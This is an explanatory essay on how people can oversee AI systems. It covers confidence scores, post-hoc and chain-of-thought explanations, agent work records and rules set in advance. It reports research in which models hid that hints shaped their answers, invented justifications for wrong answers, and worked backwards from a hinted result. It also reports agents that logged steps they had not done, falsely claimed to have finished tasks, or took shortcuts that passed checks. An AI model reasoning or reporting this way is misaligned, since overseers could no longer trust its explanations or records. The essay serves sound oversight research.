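A confidence score usually comes from the same calculation as the output. If a calcified artery looks very much like blood, that resemblance will cause both the wrong flag and its high score. The radiologist can use the score if the hospital has checked how often flags with similar scores were right in the past, but she is then relying on the hospital's count as well as on the software.

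AI agents can also appear confident without stating a number. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that put a green check mark beside each requirement an agent had apparently met. One participant said the check marks made the system look 100% confident. The marks came from the agent's own record of its work, so a step that the agent wrongly recorded as complete also got a check mark.

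### Explanations given afterwards

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and its reply may be wrong even if the answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When the model was asked how it had done this, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one. An attribution graph showed that it had also used a kind of memorised table for adding numbers of roughly that size, which the reply did not mention.

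One odd case does not show that such explanations are useless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different person, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

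gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

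However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The predictors were AI models, so people might gain more or less from the same explanations. The test also measures only whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, not whether that behaviour is good. A model that diagnosed heart disease in every man over 50 would score very well if its explanations accurately described that rule. An overseer would need to know some cardiology to see what was wrong with it.

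### Visible reasoning

Visible reasoning looks like better evidence because the model writes it before it answers. Barez and colleagues argue that it explains an answer only if the steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, and they leave out no important cause. They also require the reasoning to be sound, but this condition is doubtful, as they partly concede, because a model could reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

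Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out causes of its answer by adding a hint to a question. They find cases where the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another test, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out several steps that ended in 4, but its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to pick an intermediate value that would produce that answer.

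An overseer can learn little from reasoning that doesn't mention a hint's influence when such mentions are this rare. Suppose that hints determined 100 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the reasoning mentioned this for 25 of those 100. Of the 975 answers without a mention, 75 would still come from hints. That is 7.7%, compared with 10% of all answers. A mention would be a strong reason to investigate.

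What an overseer can learn also depends on whether she sees the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with hints acknowledged in 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of answers. The second paper's figures come from counting keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

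The studies used different models and ways of scoring, so the higher figures don't show that models' reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Scoring alone can change the result considerably. In *Lie to Me*, one method rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6%.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They argue that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, since a hint can influence the steps a model writes. For example, it might lead the model to consider one option first and find a good argument for it, which would then be a real cause of the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, more than half of some models' explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

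This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false. But an overseer would still want to know that a hint had led the model to the argument, even if the argument was good. Barez and colleagues think visible reasoning is useful for monitoring and communication, but that anyone who treats it as an explanation should first test whether it is faithful. Many researchers do not seem to run such tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the technique relied on visible reasoning as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. The estimate is rough, because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

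Visible reasoning may also become less useful over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training on people's ratings can teach a model to be convincing as well as to flatter, because raters who can't tell whether an answer is right may approve of it for sounding right. The same could happen to explanations, which would then be most misleading on the questions where people most need help.

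An early experiment shows that training can produce false justifications, though the reward was not based on human approval. Exame reports that in 2025 researchers at Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints. The models often invented arguments for the wrong answer instead of writing that they had followed the hint. Because the reward was for the choice of answer, the models apparently learned to justify it as a side effect.

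Later work is less alarming about ordinary models. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that training had taught models to hide reasons people would disapprove of. If it had, explanations should have misled the predictors most often when cases differed in characteristics such as sex or race. But when models estimated people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not affect how often explanations were highly misleading. Changing education made highly misleading explanations about 1.4 times as likely, and changing occupation made them about 1.25 times as likely. It seems that the models had trouble stating their most relevant criteria and were not hiding a bias. However, these were yes-or-no questions about a handful of facts, and models might behave differently when they write long arguments for people to rate.

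### What agents record about their own work

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and its overseer often has to judge the result from a record of those steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser, and its record combined summaries, screenshots and descriptions of its actions.

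In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could correct it as it worked. Together, a person and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Small errors changed the results. In the faulty pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

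The second study compared three types of summary of finished tasks. When the agent's result was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which could explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong results often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible plan but not whether the agent carried out each step properly.

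For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the results were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
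| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Participants caught exactly as many errors with either display, so the whole difference comes from their accepting two more correct results with the new one. They found errors faster with the new display, but were more confident when they missed them. With only 12 participants, even the differences in speed and confidence are uncertain. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which several said they would not bother to do in everyday life.

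Even a complete record might not have helped. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) mention a system whose five agents took 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart.

### The right number from the wrong method

Passi and Singh also spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do routine research. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group. The agent's final numbers were within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed an automatic check.

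When the scientists reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

The scientists could catch this because the record showed what the agent had done, and they had the time and knowledge to compare it with the proper method. Someone who knew only that the output was a plausible speed would have accepted it. The system's own record was good evidence in this case, but it helped only because people were able to check it.

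### Evidence from outside the system

The most direct remedy is to use evidence that the system did not produce. The pizza customer could have looked in the cart, and the radiologist can read the scan before she sees the flag. For an agent that makes payments, the bank's statement is a better check than the agent's report. Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which some reported completing a task when the computer's state showed that they had not.

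The overseer still needs to know whether the outside evidence is independent. A second AI model may have learned from similar data, like the models that all misread the same 138 head scans. Exame mentions a similar worry about using one model to monitor another from the same family. She must also know how to interpret the evidence. A bank statement shows that a payment went through, but not whether the invoice was genuine.

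### Outputs that are easier to check than to produce

Some outputs take a long time to find but only a moment to verify. If software marks a possible bleed, a radiologist can look there first. Many outputs are only partly this easy to verify. Anyone can open the recipes on the agent's list and see whether they contain tuna, but to learn whether the agent missed any, they would have to search the site again. One participant in the Microsoft Research studies similarly complained that they could check only particular facts and had to trust the agent to search thoroughly.

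A radiologist can check a suspected bleed that an AI system flags on a head scan by looking at one place, but if the system flags nothing, she has to read the whole scan to confirm that there is no bleed.

People can sometimes choose a method that is easier to check. In the biology laboratory, one task was to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A trained classifier might have done this well, but the lead researcher preferred a simpler rule, which counted the leg as moving if its speed was above a fixed threshold, because he could draw the threshold on a graph and see whether it made sense.

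Checking an output requires knowing what would make it right, which can be unclear. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed the estimated price wanted to use different figures, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price. In work like the fly experiment, even a correct output may not be enough, because scientists also care how someone obtained it.

### Records designed for review

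*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) bases the choice of what to record on the questions a reviewer will have to answer, whereas developers usually record whatever is easy to record. Suppose one hospital agent reads patients' files and another sends messages to an outside company. A plain log would show that both agents had permission for what they did, but not whether information from a file had ended up in a message.

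Janssen argues that to answer that question, the record must classify events in the terms that matter, such as "confidential patient data" and "recipient outside the hospital", and show how they are related, in this case whether the message's contents came from the file. Similarly, a log can show that an agent acted at 3:02 without showing whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. Longer logs would not help if they lacked this information. Janssen has designed an experiment to compare expert panels using plain records with panels using enriched ones, but has not yet reported results.

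The designer of such a record needs to know in advance which questions will matter after something goes wrong, and the reviewer needs to know whether the record is true. Janssen accepts that a record could meet these requirements and still be incomplete or dishonest. If an agent classified its own data and mistook a confidential file for a public one, the record would list the file as public. A classification supplied by the hospital's file system would be more trustworthy.

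A good display can also direct attention to the few signs that matter. In the laboratory, the lead researcher checked one analysis with a graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately when the fly walks, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. But the graph could not reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooked this could attach every label to the wrong frame of the video. The lines would still alternate, so a person would suspect the error only if they knew how the languages differ.

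### Rules set before an agent acts

Under Baum and colleagues' proposal, the overseer does part of the work before the agent starts. In the example of the professor with the correspondence agent, some of the limits she sets can work regardless of what the agent reports about itself. If the computer blocks the agent from sending attachments outside the university, the agent can't send out an unpublished manuscript that way, however good its reasons look.

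The rules for when the agent must hand a decision back to the professor are more vulnerable. Baum and colleagues suggest that an agent could consult her when it is uncertain, when a situation is new or when the stakes are high. But an agent that misread a message might be quite certain of its reading, so a rule based on its uncertainty would not make it consult her. A rule that sent her every message about a student's supervision would be safer, provided something other than the agent identified those messages.

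When the overseer inspects the agent's work, she again depends on evidence from the system itself, because Baum and colleagues expect her to read the justifications it gave for its choices. They rely on the claim that such reasons can faithfully explain what a suitably built system does. The experiments with hints are a good reason to test that claim on each system before depending on it. Baum and colleagues say that if an agent cannot meet their requirements, including that people can inspect what it does, people should postpone using it.

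Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the arrangement can fail. The professor may leave out something important, the system may not turn her rules into a form the agent can use, the agent may not follow them, or nobody may read the records carefully. She can correct her own omissions if she knows her job well. She needs evidence of what the agent did to discover that it isn't following a rule, and she will probably need the developer's help to fix the cause. They also warn that written rules and regular reviews can become a ritual that gives an appearance of control.

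Setting rules takes expertise as well as time. The biologists disagreed about how much of the method to include in their instructions to an agent. With short instructions, the agent had to fill in the method itself and did slightly worse. Detailed instructions prevented some mistakes, but they cost more to run and required a scientist to foresee where the agent might go wrong. The project's supervisor worried that very detailed instructions could contain the solution, in which case the agent's success would be weak evidence of its ability. That is a problem when testing the agent, but it may be acceptable to a laboratory that only wants a correct analysis. Even then, a scientist who has to spell out every step might prefer to write the program herself.
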